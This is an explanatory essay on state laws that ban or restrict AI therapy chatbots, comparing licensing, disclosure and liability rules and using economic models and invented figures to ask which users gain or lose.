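# Minimum quality standards for AI advice: who gains and who loses

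## What a minimum quality standard is and whom it can affect

A minimum quality standard is a rule that forbids selling a service that falls below a stated level of quality, or selling it without stated qualifications or approval. Governments have long applied such rules to doctors, lawyers and therapists, and some now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) that gives advice in the same fields. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Such a rule can protect some people from bad advice while depriving others of a useful service, and it changes what firms and licensed professionals earn.

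A hypothetical woman in Chicago has mild depression and cannot pay a therapist $150 a session. In the summer of 2025 she starts talking to Ash, a real app that the New York company Slingshot AI markets as "the first AI designed for therapy". Ash was free at its launch, with charges planned for later. ClearHealthCosts (2026), a news site on health prices, says such apps appeal to people because therapy is hard to get: insurers are reluctant to pay, and some people cannot easily travel to a session. Illinois then passes a law reserving therapy for licensed humans, and Ash stops serving the state. Newsday reported that people who downloaded the app there saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. The woman can still use ChatGPT, which is not marketed as therapy and which many of the new state laws do not cover. Whether the law has helped her depends on what Ash was doing for her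 and what she does now.

### Five ways to treat the same app

Illinois used occupational licensing, a type of minimum quality standard that lets only people who meet set requirements practise an occupation. Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR, 2025) treats licensing as the most restrictive model available and reserves it for work with a high potential for harm. Its reviewers ask what damage a well-meaning but untrained person would probably do in the job. A state could set a different type of minimum standard, such as a law that let any therapy app operate once it had passed a safety test. The woman in Chicago could then use Ash if it passed.

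Certification is a public mark of quality that sellers may earn but don't need in order to trade. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) distinguishes a licence, which legally protects both the title and the practice of an occupation, from certification, which protects only the title. Under certification, Ash could keep serving her without the mark, and she could decide how much its absence mattered. The labels are unreliable in practice. For example, a "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing facility, so the certificate is actually a licence.

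A disclosure rule requires sellers to tell buyers certain facts but doesn't otherwise restrict the sale. Utah has one for mental health chatbots. According to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026), the chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. A chatbot that meets Utah's rule can still be considered to be providing therapy illegally in Illinois.

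A liability rule also leaves the app on sale, but makes its maker pay if it injures someone. Ash might then cost more, by roughly what the company expected to pay out per user, and the company would have a reason to make it safer. The rule protects only people who can show in court that the app caused their injury. State legislators introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools in the first half of 2026 and passed none of them in that time, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). One of the failed bills would have made chatbot providers liable even where they had acted reasonably.

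### What the user knows, and what she would use instead

Economists usually defend minimum quality standards by pointing to asymmetric information, where sellers know the quality of a service and buyers do not. Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, use the example of oranges, whose quality the buyer discovers only by eating them. If buyers could judge quality beforehand, and the market had no other problems, a standard would only take choices away from them. When they cannot, a standard may help, and Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that it does in a number of cases.

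Therapy apps are harder to judge than oranges, because a user who feels better after two months does not know whether she would have felt better anyway. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, a University of Illinois interview about the state's ban, Gerke said that no one knows how the tools are trained, whether they are safe, or whether they work as intended. If she is right, even the makers partly lack this information. Slingshot's own study of Ash followed 300 people without a control group, so the company cannot tell the effect of its conversations from a placebo effect. The companies do know more than anyone else about what users type and what the software answers. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a summary of a workshop at the university's institute for human-centered AI, notes that industry holds most of these chat data. What sellers know matters for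 the choice of policy instrument, because a disclosure rule can give buyers only the information that sellers have.

Describing what a ban does to a user requires two more terms. Consumer surplus is the value a buyer gets from a service minus the price paid. The outside option is what a person would use if the service were not available, which may be nothing. In an invented example, Ash costs $20 a month, and two users each believe it is worth $50 to them. It is worth that much to one of them, but it makes the other worse, and she would have paid $40 to avoid that harm. A free chatbot would give the first user $20 of value and do the second $80 of damage.

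| Monthly surplus | With the app | With a free chatbot | With nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User whom the app helps | $50 − $20 = $30 | $20 | $0 |
| User whom the app harms | −$40 − $20 = −$60 | −$80 | $0 |

A ban costs the first user $10 if she moves to the chatbot and $30 if she gives up on help altogether. The second user gains $60 if she stops, but loses $20 if she moves to the chatbot. So the same ban can help or hurt a person whom the app was harming, depending on what she does next. Economists call the movement of users from a banned service to another, better or worse, displacement. Judging a ban therefore requires an estimate of what users will do after it, as well as of how good or bad the banned apps are.

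### Who delivers the service, or how well it works

An input standard regulates who or what provides a service, and an outcome standard regulates how well the service performs. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, makes a similar distinction between licensing, which controls who may enter an occupation, and performance regulation. Under performance regulation, anyone may enter, but an authority monitors practitioners' work, whatever their methods, and forces out those who fail.

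The AI therapy laws are mostly input standards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires that a licensed individual conduct the therapy, so Ash could not legally act as a therapist there however well it scored on a test. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) notes that the bans rest largely on the states' authority to license mental health professionals. Vermont still allows services that are part of a study under an ethics board, and medical software that a professional prescribes. Tennessee forbids AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, which looks more like protecting a title than banning the practice, although Ruder counts it among the seven.

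Officials have a reason to prefer standards based on inputs. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the law, told the Associated Press that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI cannot truly replicate these at present. A standard based on results would also require a way to test them. The Stanford HAI workshop found the available methods weak because the most dangerous conversations are rare and hard to simulate, a single session reveals little about months of use, and models change so quickly that safety findings go out of date.

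A drawback of the input approach is that evidence about how well an app works does not change whether it is allowed. Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth laboratory ran the first known randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment, complained in the same Associated Press story that Illinois offered no clear pathway for showing that an app is safe and effective. A licence is itself an indirect guarantee, since it certifies a therapist's training rather than how the therapist's clients fare. The argument for regulating inputs therefore depends heavily on the poor state of testing, and it will weaken if testing improves. Connecticut has set up a pilot for up to five independent organizations to assess AI models, Manatt Health reports. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa proposed going further and licensing AI providers themselves, with a two-year provisional period under state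 supervision, but both legislatures adjourned for the year without enacting the bills.

### Six groups

Users who can reach a professional have the money or insurance to pay for therapy and a therapist with free hours. They lose little if an app is banned because they have a good alternative, though they may wait longer or pay more if others turn to the same therapists. Users who cannot reach a professional are in the position of the woman in Chicago. Even people with insurance can be in this group, since Stanford HAI notes that they often wait months for an appointment.

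Users at high risk of harm include people with suicidal thoughts and people whose illness a chatbot can worsen. Stanford HAI gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which constant reassurance may reinforce the compulsions. Some people in this group have access to a professional and others don't. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who had a therapist but told only the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death. A law against therapy apps might well not have applied to the chatbot she used.

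Licensed professionals may gain clients, or at least keep them. *Illinois bans AI therapy*, a comment from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the governor of Illinois describing the law, when he signed it, as "also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers. A motive like this is a reason to ask for evidence that a rule benefits patients, though it does not make the rule bad for them. Professionals also lose something, because several of the laws limit how they may use AI in their own practices.

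Makers of purpose-built services, such as Slingshot, design or market an AI product for one field and bear the direct cost of meeting a standard. Conference slides from the Society for Digital Mental Health describe such firms paying for clinical validation and still facing withdrawal from a market because guidance is ambiguous. The slides cite Ash, which left the United Kingdom in January 2026. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, closed in 2025, and its founder attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of getting authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration.

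The same slides describe general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as largely exempt, because nobody markets them as clinical tools. Their makers may even gain from a ban if the users it displaces switch to their chatbots. Stanford HAI warns of this possibility because it would move people from tailored tools to ones that no clinician has vetted. The workshop summary gives no figure for how many users have switched.

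### The total and its division

Whether a rule does more good than harm overall is one question, and its distributional effect, meaning how the gains and losses are divided among groups, is another. Suppose that 100 people use the app in the numerical example. It helps 90 of them, who move to the free chatbot after the ban and lose $10 each, or $900 together. It harms the other 10, who stop using such tools and gain $60 each, or $600. Users as a whole lose $300. Now let the damage to each of the 10 be worth $100 instead of $40. Their gain rises to $1,200 and users as a whole come out $300 ahead. The total has changed sign, and the 90 are exactly where they were. (The maker loses $2,000 a month in sales in either case, less what it saves by not running the service.)

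Even a well-chosen standard leaves some people worse off. Carl Shapiro, who modelled markets where sellers depend on their reputation for quality, concluded that the best standards in general exclude items that some consumers would like to buy. Studies that measure a standard's effects need to report how gains and losses are divided as well as the total. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that licensing an occupation in the United States destroys on average 12 percent of the value that the occupation creates for workers and consumers together. Workers bear 70 percent of that loss and consumers 30 percent, which seems at odds with the common view that licensing benefits licence holders.

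Consumer surplus measures value by what people would pay, so adding up surpluses gives a poor user's recovery less weight than a rich user's. Some writers reject such sums altogether. In *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, Dutta Roy (2026) argues that benefits to many users cannot justify letting the worst outcomes fall on a few who had no say in the design. Dutta Roy draws on John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they make the worst-off better off. That principle favours strict rules if the worst-off are the users whom chatbots drive deeper into crisis. It counts against strict rules if the worst-off are the people with no other help, though some people belong to both groups.

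### Where the evidence comes from

Five of the seven AI therapy laws date from 2026, and Rhode Island's takes effect only in January 2027, so most of the evidence on gains and losses comes from other sources. Economic models show what follows from assumptions about buyers and sellers, but not whether those assumptions hold. Studies of occupational licensing and of regulated services such as child care measure the effects of real rules on human providers by comparing stricter rules with looser ones. Randomized trials of AI advice test the software directly, though sometimes under conditions that ordinary users never get. In the Dartmouth trial, a human monitored every interaction and intervened when a reply was harmful. Audits and lawsuits can show that a failure happened without showing how common it is. Surveys can include people outside any trial, but they depend on what those people choose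 to report.

Evidence from human services applies to AI only by analogy, and each analogy has to be justified. Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out that we can learn little from this comparison about fields that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. Those two are among the fields where governments now restrict AI. Kleiner and Soltas also found that licensing looked better in occupations where it was more common, so the average loss they estimated may well overstate the harm from licensing therapists.

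Software also differs from a workforce. A person shut out by a licensing law can train and come back, whereas an app such as Ash cannot train for an Illinois licence. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that higher wages repay workers for 60 percent of what the required training costs them. One app can serve very many people at little extra cost, so excluding it may remove more supply than excluding many human practitioners would. A fault in one model can also affect all its users at once, while an incompetent therapist harms only his or her own clients. The analogy is stronger for how people respond when a rule makes a service more expensive or removes it, because their response depends mainly on their income and the available alternatives. Those alternatives now include free chatbots, which people who lose a therapy app can open on the same phone.

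## What the laws forbid and what has been seen since

At least ten US states now have laws on AI and mental health care, but what they forbid varies considerably. Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont forbid companies from offering therapy unless a human professional provides it. Colorado, Tennessee, Idaho and Nebraska forbid companies from claiming that an AI product is a therapist or gives professional care. Utah permits mental health chatbots, subject to rules on disclosure, personal data and advertising. The woman in Chicago lost access to Ash because Illinois chose the strictest of these approaches. In Colorado she could probably have kept the app, but Slingshot would have had to change its slogan.

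### Five bans on the service

An act that the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2025 bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. The word "improve" could cover a meditation class, but the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It also exempts religious counselling and support from people who have experienced mental illness themselves. Whether the act covers a product therefore depends largely on how the company describes it, and Ash's slogan made the self-help exemption hard to invoke. Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for billing and notes, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would or use it to detect emotions.

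The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) copies the central clause almost word for word, but drops the word "improve" and exempts approved research and any tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. A therapist may let an AI system talk to an existing patient if the patient consents. The penalty clause covers only breaches of confidentiality. State health officials can investigate a company that sells AI therapy and write further rules, but the act sets no fine for the sale itself.

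The Rhode Island act has been in force since 22 June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health gives the start date as 1 January 2027, but Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) shows that this date belongs to a separate act on AI companions, which the governor signed in the same month.

Rhode Island and Vermont have kept AI available mainly to people who can already reach a professional. Rhode Island makes an exception for established patients, so a resident with a therapist can have a chatbot as well, but a resident without a therapist can have only a chatbot that the FDA has cleared. Vermont lets professionals use AI tools if they review and approve the resulting services, and lets them prescribe or recommend FDA-authorized software.

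The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies and other entities from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of a study that an ethics board has approved. The act counts unlicensed psychotherapists as professionals, so it separates humans from software more than trained people from untrained ones. This weakens the case for it as a guarantee of training. The act defines mental health services as care that uses both therapeutic conversation and decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that comforts people without choosing a treatment for them may fall outside that definition, and a court may have to decide.

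The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) uses a test based on design. It forbids providers to make available an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. A separate clause forbids them to claim that a system can give such care, or to call any feature or avatar a therapist, counselor or doctor. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of their counselors, and therapists may use it only for administrative tasks. Nevada also offers modest help to people who lose an app, by requiring its health officials to publish information about free or low-cost help in a crisis and about how to use AI when seeking care.

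Maine's governor signed the state's ban on 13 April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Orrick summarizes it as forbidding anyone to advertise or offer therapy through an internet-based AI system unless a licensed professional provides the service. The ban exempts approved research, as well as tools that the federal health department or its Medicare agency has authorized. Orrick gives 14 July as the start date, but Becker's gives 29 July.

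### Laws on what a company may claim

Tennessee's law is less than a page long. Its main sentence, quoted by LexBlog (2026), bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from representing to the public that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". Private individuals can sue over violations. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted a similar law in the same week. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska followed on 14 April with a law that forbids a chatbot to present itself as designed to provide professional mental health care.

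Colorado's case is harder to classify because the bill changed in the legislature. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The act that the governor signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits that clause. It forbids therapists to let an AI system counsel a client unless the therapist is taking part at the same time. It also forbids anyone to suggest, in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs, that the system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that users' data are protected as a therapist's notes are. Coaching, journaling and other wellness tools are exempt if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and they state clearly that they are no substitute for clinical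 care.

Of the state laws described here, only Utah's lets a supplier charged under the state's professional licensing law defend itself by showing that it filed a safety policy and followed it. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the policy must describe how licensed therapists took part in development and what tests are done, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. This outcome standard is voluntary. The company runs the tests itself, and the act lets it rely on internal audits.

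The defence would be pointless if Utah's licensing law could never apply to a chatbot. Other states also ban unlicensed therapy, so a regulator in a state with no AI statute, or in Colorado, might try to use that ban against an app.

| What the law does | State and start date | Whom it binds | Penalty or remedy | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the service | Nevada, July 2025 | AI providers; therapists; public schools | Up to $15,000 per violation | Self-help products that do not purport to give professional care |
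| Forbids the service | Illinois, August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy; therapists | Up to $10,000 per violation | Self-help, peer support, religious counselling |
| Forbids the service | Vermont, June 2026 | Companies and other entities; professionals | State action or private suit under consumer law | Approved studies; AI tools under a professional's review |
| Forbids the service | Rhode Island, June 2026 | Anyone offering therapy; therapists | No fine set for the sale itself | FDA-cleared tools, approved research, self-help |
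| Forbids the service | Maine, July 2026 | Anyone offering therapy; therapists | Unfair-trade law; discipline of therapists | Approved research; federally authorized tools |
| Forbids the claim | Tennessee, July 2026 | Developers and deployers | Private suit | Services that make no such claim |
| Forbids the claim | Colorado, August 2026 | Anyone making the claim; therapists | Consumer protection law; discipline of therapists | Wellness tools with a disclaimer |
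| Sets terms of sale | Utah, May 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation | Chatbots that follow the rules |

### Why the published counts differ

Ruder listed seven states with bans in November 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health had named the same seven in July and credited the Transparency Coalition, a group that tracks AI legislation, so the two lists may well have a common origin. Both include Colorado and Tennessee, whose laws govern claims, but omit Idaho and Nebraska, which passed laws of the same kind. Five states forbid the service itself, and at least nine forbid either the service or the claim.

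Colorado's law may appear on lists of bans because of how its sponsors describe it. Digital Health Insights (2026) quotes Representative Gretchen Rydin as saying that the law requires a licensed human provider to administer all psychotherapy. That is accurate for clinics and therapists, but the law does not stop a software company that employs no therapists and does not claim to offer therapy. The clause that would have done so was left out of the final version.

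A researcher who used the list of seven to study the effects of bans would treat Colorado and Tennessee as places where the apps are illegal, and might use Nebraska and Idaho as examples of states without a law. Both mistakes would tend to make bans look less effective than they are.

### Where general-purpose chatbots stand

The woman in Chicago now types to ChatGPT what she used to type to Ash. Nevada's ban would not cover that conversation, because OpenAI did not program ChatGPT specifically to provide mental health care. The Illinois definition is broad enough that it might, but OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as therapy and could try to rely on the self-help exemption. In Maine, *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, a statement from the House Democrats, said the bill would ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace live therapists. The law does stop clinics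 from handing patients over to a chatbot, but according to Orrick's summary, people at home can still confide in one.

For makers of general-purpose chatbots, the rules on claims are a greater risk. Colorado's rule covers an AI system's outputs as well as its advertising, so a chatbot that told a user it was a licensed psychologist could put its maker in breach, whatever the product was for. Nevada's equivalent applies only where the provider knowingly caused or programmed the statement, and a company could respond that a user had asked the chatbot to play the part. Utah's definition of a mental health chatbot may have the widest reach. It covers software that holds conversations like those with a therapist if a reasonable person would believe that it can help manage a mental health condition. The argument for including ChatGPT gets stronger as more people believe it can do this, but inclusion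 would bring disclosure and data rules, not a ban.

Makers of purpose-built apps can respond by changing their labels. An app that offers "coaching" instead of "therapy" has a good chance of escaping the rules on claims and a stronger position under the Illinois exemption. Nevada's design test is harder to escape, at least on paper, because the software would still do the same thing. If many apps are relabeled, users will keep the service but know less about what it is for, which would be a poor result for a law meant to protect buyers who cannot judge quality.

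### What supporters and critics make of the laws

Supporters argue mainly from cases of severe harm. Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025) quotes Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois bill, on people in crisis who "unknowingly turned to AI for help" and received dangerous advice. In Rhode Island, Senator Lori Urso spoke of distressed people whom chatbots had encouraged to harm themselves or had failed to properly discourage. The press release that quotes Urso, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), also refers to parents who told Congress about conversations teenagers had with AI companions before dying.

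These cases support some rules better than others. A person who does not know that a therapist is software would benefit from a ban on false claims or from a disclosure rule. A teenager confiding in a companion app would get little protection from a ban on selling therapy, because the company does not sell the app as therapy. Rhode Island's separate act on companions addresses this, and it fits the reported deaths more closely than the therapy ban does. From January 2027, developers must have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, refer them to a crisis service, and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

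Supporters also make an argument about quality of care that does not depend on deaths. Beth Bixby, who runs Tides Family Services, wrote in support of the Rhode Island bill that trust and clinical judgment are central to results, especially for young people in the justice and child welfare systems. This is plausible for clients who could otherwise lose a human therapist. In a statement from the Colorado House Democrats, Senator Judy Amabile objected to AI models "claiming to offer low-cost care" and said the new law would ensure that patients received human care. The law limits what companies may say and what therapists may do, but it does not make human care cheaper.

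The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for the state's bill, and it lists the integrity of licensed professionals alongside public safety among its concerns. Supporters of the Maine bill wrote in the Sun Journal that its sponsor had drafted it with others, including Spurwink, a behavioral health provider.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could "prematurely deny" residents a safe and effective new treatment. The foundation adds that the bill began as a narrow ban on AI counselling in public schools and grew into restrictions on the whole field. Its argument assumes that such treatments exist or soon will, and is strongest against laws that give a good product no way to qualify. The Nevada and Illinois bans, both from 2025, contain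 no exemption for research or for products with FDA clearance. All three bans from 2026 exempt approved research, and each leaves some room for tools with federal authorization. Nicholas Jacobson's complaint that Illinois offered no pathway for showing that an app works therefore applies less to the newer laws. The pathway may still be too expensive for small firms, as Woebot's founder said of the FDA process.

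Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) finds that laws on AI and mental health, like those on companion chatbots, increasingly attract support from both parties. Colorado's Senate passed such a bill by 33 votes to 2, and its House then gave final approval by 64 to none, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026).

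### Bills that stalled, and the federal government

Most proposals fail. Legislators in 45 states introduced 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 20 states enacted 29 of them, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026). California's governor vetoed one bill in this field, SB 903, in autumn 2026 and signed another, AB 1979. Missouri's legislature sent its governor a bill containing a ban on AI therapy chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), but Missouri was not on Ruder's list in November.

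New York's S7263, which was in the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, would go further than any of the enacted laws. It would make companies liable when a chatbot gives the kind of substantive advice that licensed professionals give, in law and medicine as well as therapy. The bill covers the advice rather than the marketing, so ChatGPT would be as exposed as Ash. That would close the gap that now lets displaced users move to general-purpose chatbots. It would also put at risk the free help that people without a professional currently get, in far more fields than mental health. MultiState notes that lawmakers elsewhere are considering licensing rules for AI in nursing and legal services.

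The federal government may yet override some of these laws. A White House framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that federal law displace state AI laws, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). An earlier executive order had required the Commerce Department to evaluate those laws. The wiki reports that the department has already identified some as "onerous", but Manatt Health's later review of the second quarter found that the department had not yet published the evaluation. Manatt thought the order had probably contributed to a lawsuit in Colorado and reported no other action by the Justice Department. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the bans stand unless Congress or a court removes them. States could also reasonably argue that therapy bans fall under their traditional power to license professions.

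### What has happened since the bans

The clearest observed effect is the withdrawal of Ash from Illinois. Newsday's report shows that people there were using it, but not how many lost access or what they did next.

No fine or court judgment under any of the five bans appears to be on the public record. This is weak evidence about how strictly states will enforce them, because the three bans from 2026 have been in force for less than six months and Illinois must hold a hearing before it can fine anyone. A ban can also work without fines if companies leave because they expect to be fined, as happened with Ash. A well-known company with investors has more to lose from a $10,000 penalty for each violation than an anonymous developer abroad does. If the more careful firms are the ones that leave, the average quality of the remaining apps could fall, but nobody has surveyed the apps on offer in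 Illinois before and after the ban.

There is even less evidence of displacement, since the Stanford HAI workshop's warning about it was a prediction. Some of Ash's users have probably moved to a general-purpose chatbot, but there appears to be no public count of them.

### The comparison that would answer the question

No published study appears to compare the use of AI for mental health, or its results, in states with and without bans. Comparing Illinois alone before and after August 2025 would mislead, because chatbot use was growing everywhere. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in other states from the change in Illinois, which economists call a difference-in-differences comparison. The figures below are invented and refer to adults with depression.

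| What they use | State with a ban, before and after | Other states, before and after | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy app | 6% to 1% | 6% to 7% | −6 points |
| General-purpose chatbot | 20% to 28% | 20% to 25% | +3 points |
| Human therapist | 30% to 31% | 30% to 30% | +1 point |

Use of general-purpose chatbots rose by eight points in the state with the ban, but five of those points would have come anyway. If nobody uses more than one kind of help, of every six people whom the ban kept from an app, three turned to a chatbot, one found a therapist, and two went without either. The calculation assumes that the states would have followed the same trend without the ban. Researchers could partly check this assumption by comparing the states' trends before the ban.

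A survey of this kind would need state-level samples from before the summer of 2025, large enough to measure the use of a product that few people use. It would also need to ask about income, insurance, waiting times and past suicidal thoughts, since an average would hide differences between groups. Nevada and Illinois are the best candidates because their bans are the oldest. Colorado would be a useful third case. If apps stay on sale there without the word "therapy", comparing it with Illinois would help separate the effect of losing the product from the effect of losing the label.

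Measuring harm is more difficult. Suppose a state has 1,500 suicides a year, 25 of them among the 50,000 residents who use therapy apps. A ban that prevented half of those 25 deaths would lower the state's total by 12 or 13. Chance alone moves an annual count of that size by about 39 in either direction (the square root of 1,500). State death records would therefore not reveal even a large effect on users, whether the ban prevented deaths or caused them. Emergency visits are more common, so counting them would help somewhat.

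Researchers would learn more by following the app's users. They could have matched people who had Ash on their phones when it left Illinois with similar users in neighbouring states where it stayed, and asked both groups every month about their symptoms and where they turned for help. Slingshot knows who those users were, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see whether conversations about depression rose in Illinois after Ash left. All four companies have a stake in the answer, so an outside team would have to do the analysis. It would also have to track down people who stopped replying, because those who got worse may be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

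Rhode Island's act on companions will produce one set of public data, because developers must report to the attorney general each year how often their safety procedures were triggered. Those reports will start after the state's therapy ban, so there will be no earlier data to compare them with. If a state passed a ban that took effect six months later, researchers would have time to question users while they still had the app.

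## Theory: when buyers cannot judge quality

Someone who judges her options correctly cannot gain from having fewer of them. If the woman in Chicago chose Ash over ChatGPT and knew how good each was, Ash was the better service for her, and the Illinois law left her with her second choice. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it takes people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Chambers and Weiss cite a formal version by the economist Nancy Bockstael, who found that a minimum quality standard makes both buyers and sellers worse off if buyers know as much about quality as sellers do.

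The reasoning fails if a ban changes the price or quality of the services that remain. For example, when a bad service leaves the market, people may be willing to pay more for the others, and better sellers may then enter. Economic models of quality standards are mostly about such effects.

If a ban leaves the remaining services unchanged, it can do good only where buyers misjudge quality or where their purchases harm other people. The user in the earlier example, who paid $20 a month for an app that made her worse, had misjudged it. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask a chatbot for reassurance at night and regret it in the morning, so her choices are a poor guide to what she wants. Other people wrongly distrust an app that would have helped them, and banning it does nothing for them.

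The usual example of harm to others is infectious disease, since a badly treated patient can infect people who had no say in the choice of doctor. Frye, in *What Could Justify Occupational Licensing Requirements?*, considers such unacceptable social effects the most promising defence of licensing. The argument fits therapy apps less well, because most of the harm from bad advice falls on the user, although a suicide also devastates a family. A strict rule can also increase the harm to others. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, gives the example of people who find licensed electricians too expensive, do their own wiring, and start fires that threaten the house next door.

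### How good sellers leave a market

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when only sellers know quality. An owner knows whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale, so all the cars sell at the same price. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality, and buyers then offer less. In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold, even though buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner.

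The same arithmetic applies to advice. Suppose sellers' quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and serving a client costs a seller q because better sellers could earn more elsewhere. Clients value the service at 1.5 times its quality, so every sale would be worth making. But they cannot tell the sellers apart, so they will pay only 1.5 times the average quality.

If everyone is selling, average quality is 0.5 and clients pay 0.75. Sellers with quality above 0.75 then lose money and leave. The average drops to 0.375 and the price to about 0.56, so sellers above that level leave too. Each round cuts the price by a quarter until nobody is selling.

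Now suppose the government forbids sales below quality L. If the best seller who stays has quality q*, the average quality is (L + q*)/2 and clients pay 0.75(L + q*). That seller stays only if the price covers their cost, q*. Setting price equal to cost gives q* = 3L. A standard of 0.1 keeps sellers with quality up to 0.3 in the market, and a standard of 0.2 keeps those up to 0.6. With a standard of one third, every seller who meets it stays in the market.

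Each sale creates a gain of half the seller's quality. With L at one third, the gains from q = 1/3 to q = 1 add up to 2/9, or about 0.22. If clients could see quality, the total would be 0.25, because sellers below one third could also make worthwhile sales. A standard above one third brings in nobody new and only removes more worthwhile sales, so the total falls to 0.19 at a standard of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.9.

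Sellers receive all of this gain, so saving a market from collapse does not by itself help buyers. When L is one third, the price is 1, which is exactly what the average service is worth to a client. Clients are therefore no better off than they were without a market.

### When a standard is likely to help

Leland's 1979 model is a general version of this example. Better sellers have higher costs, R(q), and the price that buyers will pay, p, depends on both average quality and the number of services on sale. The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the condition that determines who sells:

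p[(q* + L)/2, q* − L] = R(q*)

The left side is what buyers will pay for a service of average quality, given how many services are on offer. The right side is the cost of the best seller who stays. Without a standard, too few good sellers stay, because a good seller raises average quality for everyone but receives only the average price. A low standard raises total welfare in the blog's version of the model. As the standard rises further, the loss of supply eventually outweighs the gain in quality.

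Leland identified four conditions that make a standard more likely to help. First, buyers care a lot about differences in quality, so they gain a lot from a higher average. Second, demand is inelastic, meaning that few buyers leave when the price rises, so removing the worst sellers raises the price enough to attract better ones. Third, quality is cheap to provide at the margin, so a modest price rise attracts many better sellers. Fourth, buyers put little value on low-quality service, so they lose little when it disappears.

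According to Healthcare Economist, medicine probably meets the conditions on quality sensitivity and demand, but not the condition on cost. Svorny describes the model as a counterexample to the view that limits on entry can never improve welfare, and notes that Leland himself preferred certification.

### Who drops out when buyers differ

The clients in the worked example are all alike, so it cannot show which clients a standard hurts. Suppose there are 100 clients and 100 sellers, with the same range of quality and costs as before, and each seller can serve one client. Sixty clients have low incomes and would pay 2.2 times average quality, while the other 40 would pay 4 times. Without a standard, every seller stays in the market at a price of 1, and every client buys because the average service is worth at least 1.1 to each of them.

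| Standard | Price | Low-income clients served | Surplus of low-income clients | Surplus of high-income clients | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.43 | 30 | 0 | 46.8 | 54.6 | 101.4 |
| 0.61 | 3.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |

A standard of 0.3 is best if judged only by the total, but it removes 30 sellers and leaves 30 low-income clients without advice. The other 30 low-income clients still buy, but the price has risen to the most they are willing to pay. High-income clients also pay more, but they gain overall because the improvement in quality is worth more to them than the extra cost.

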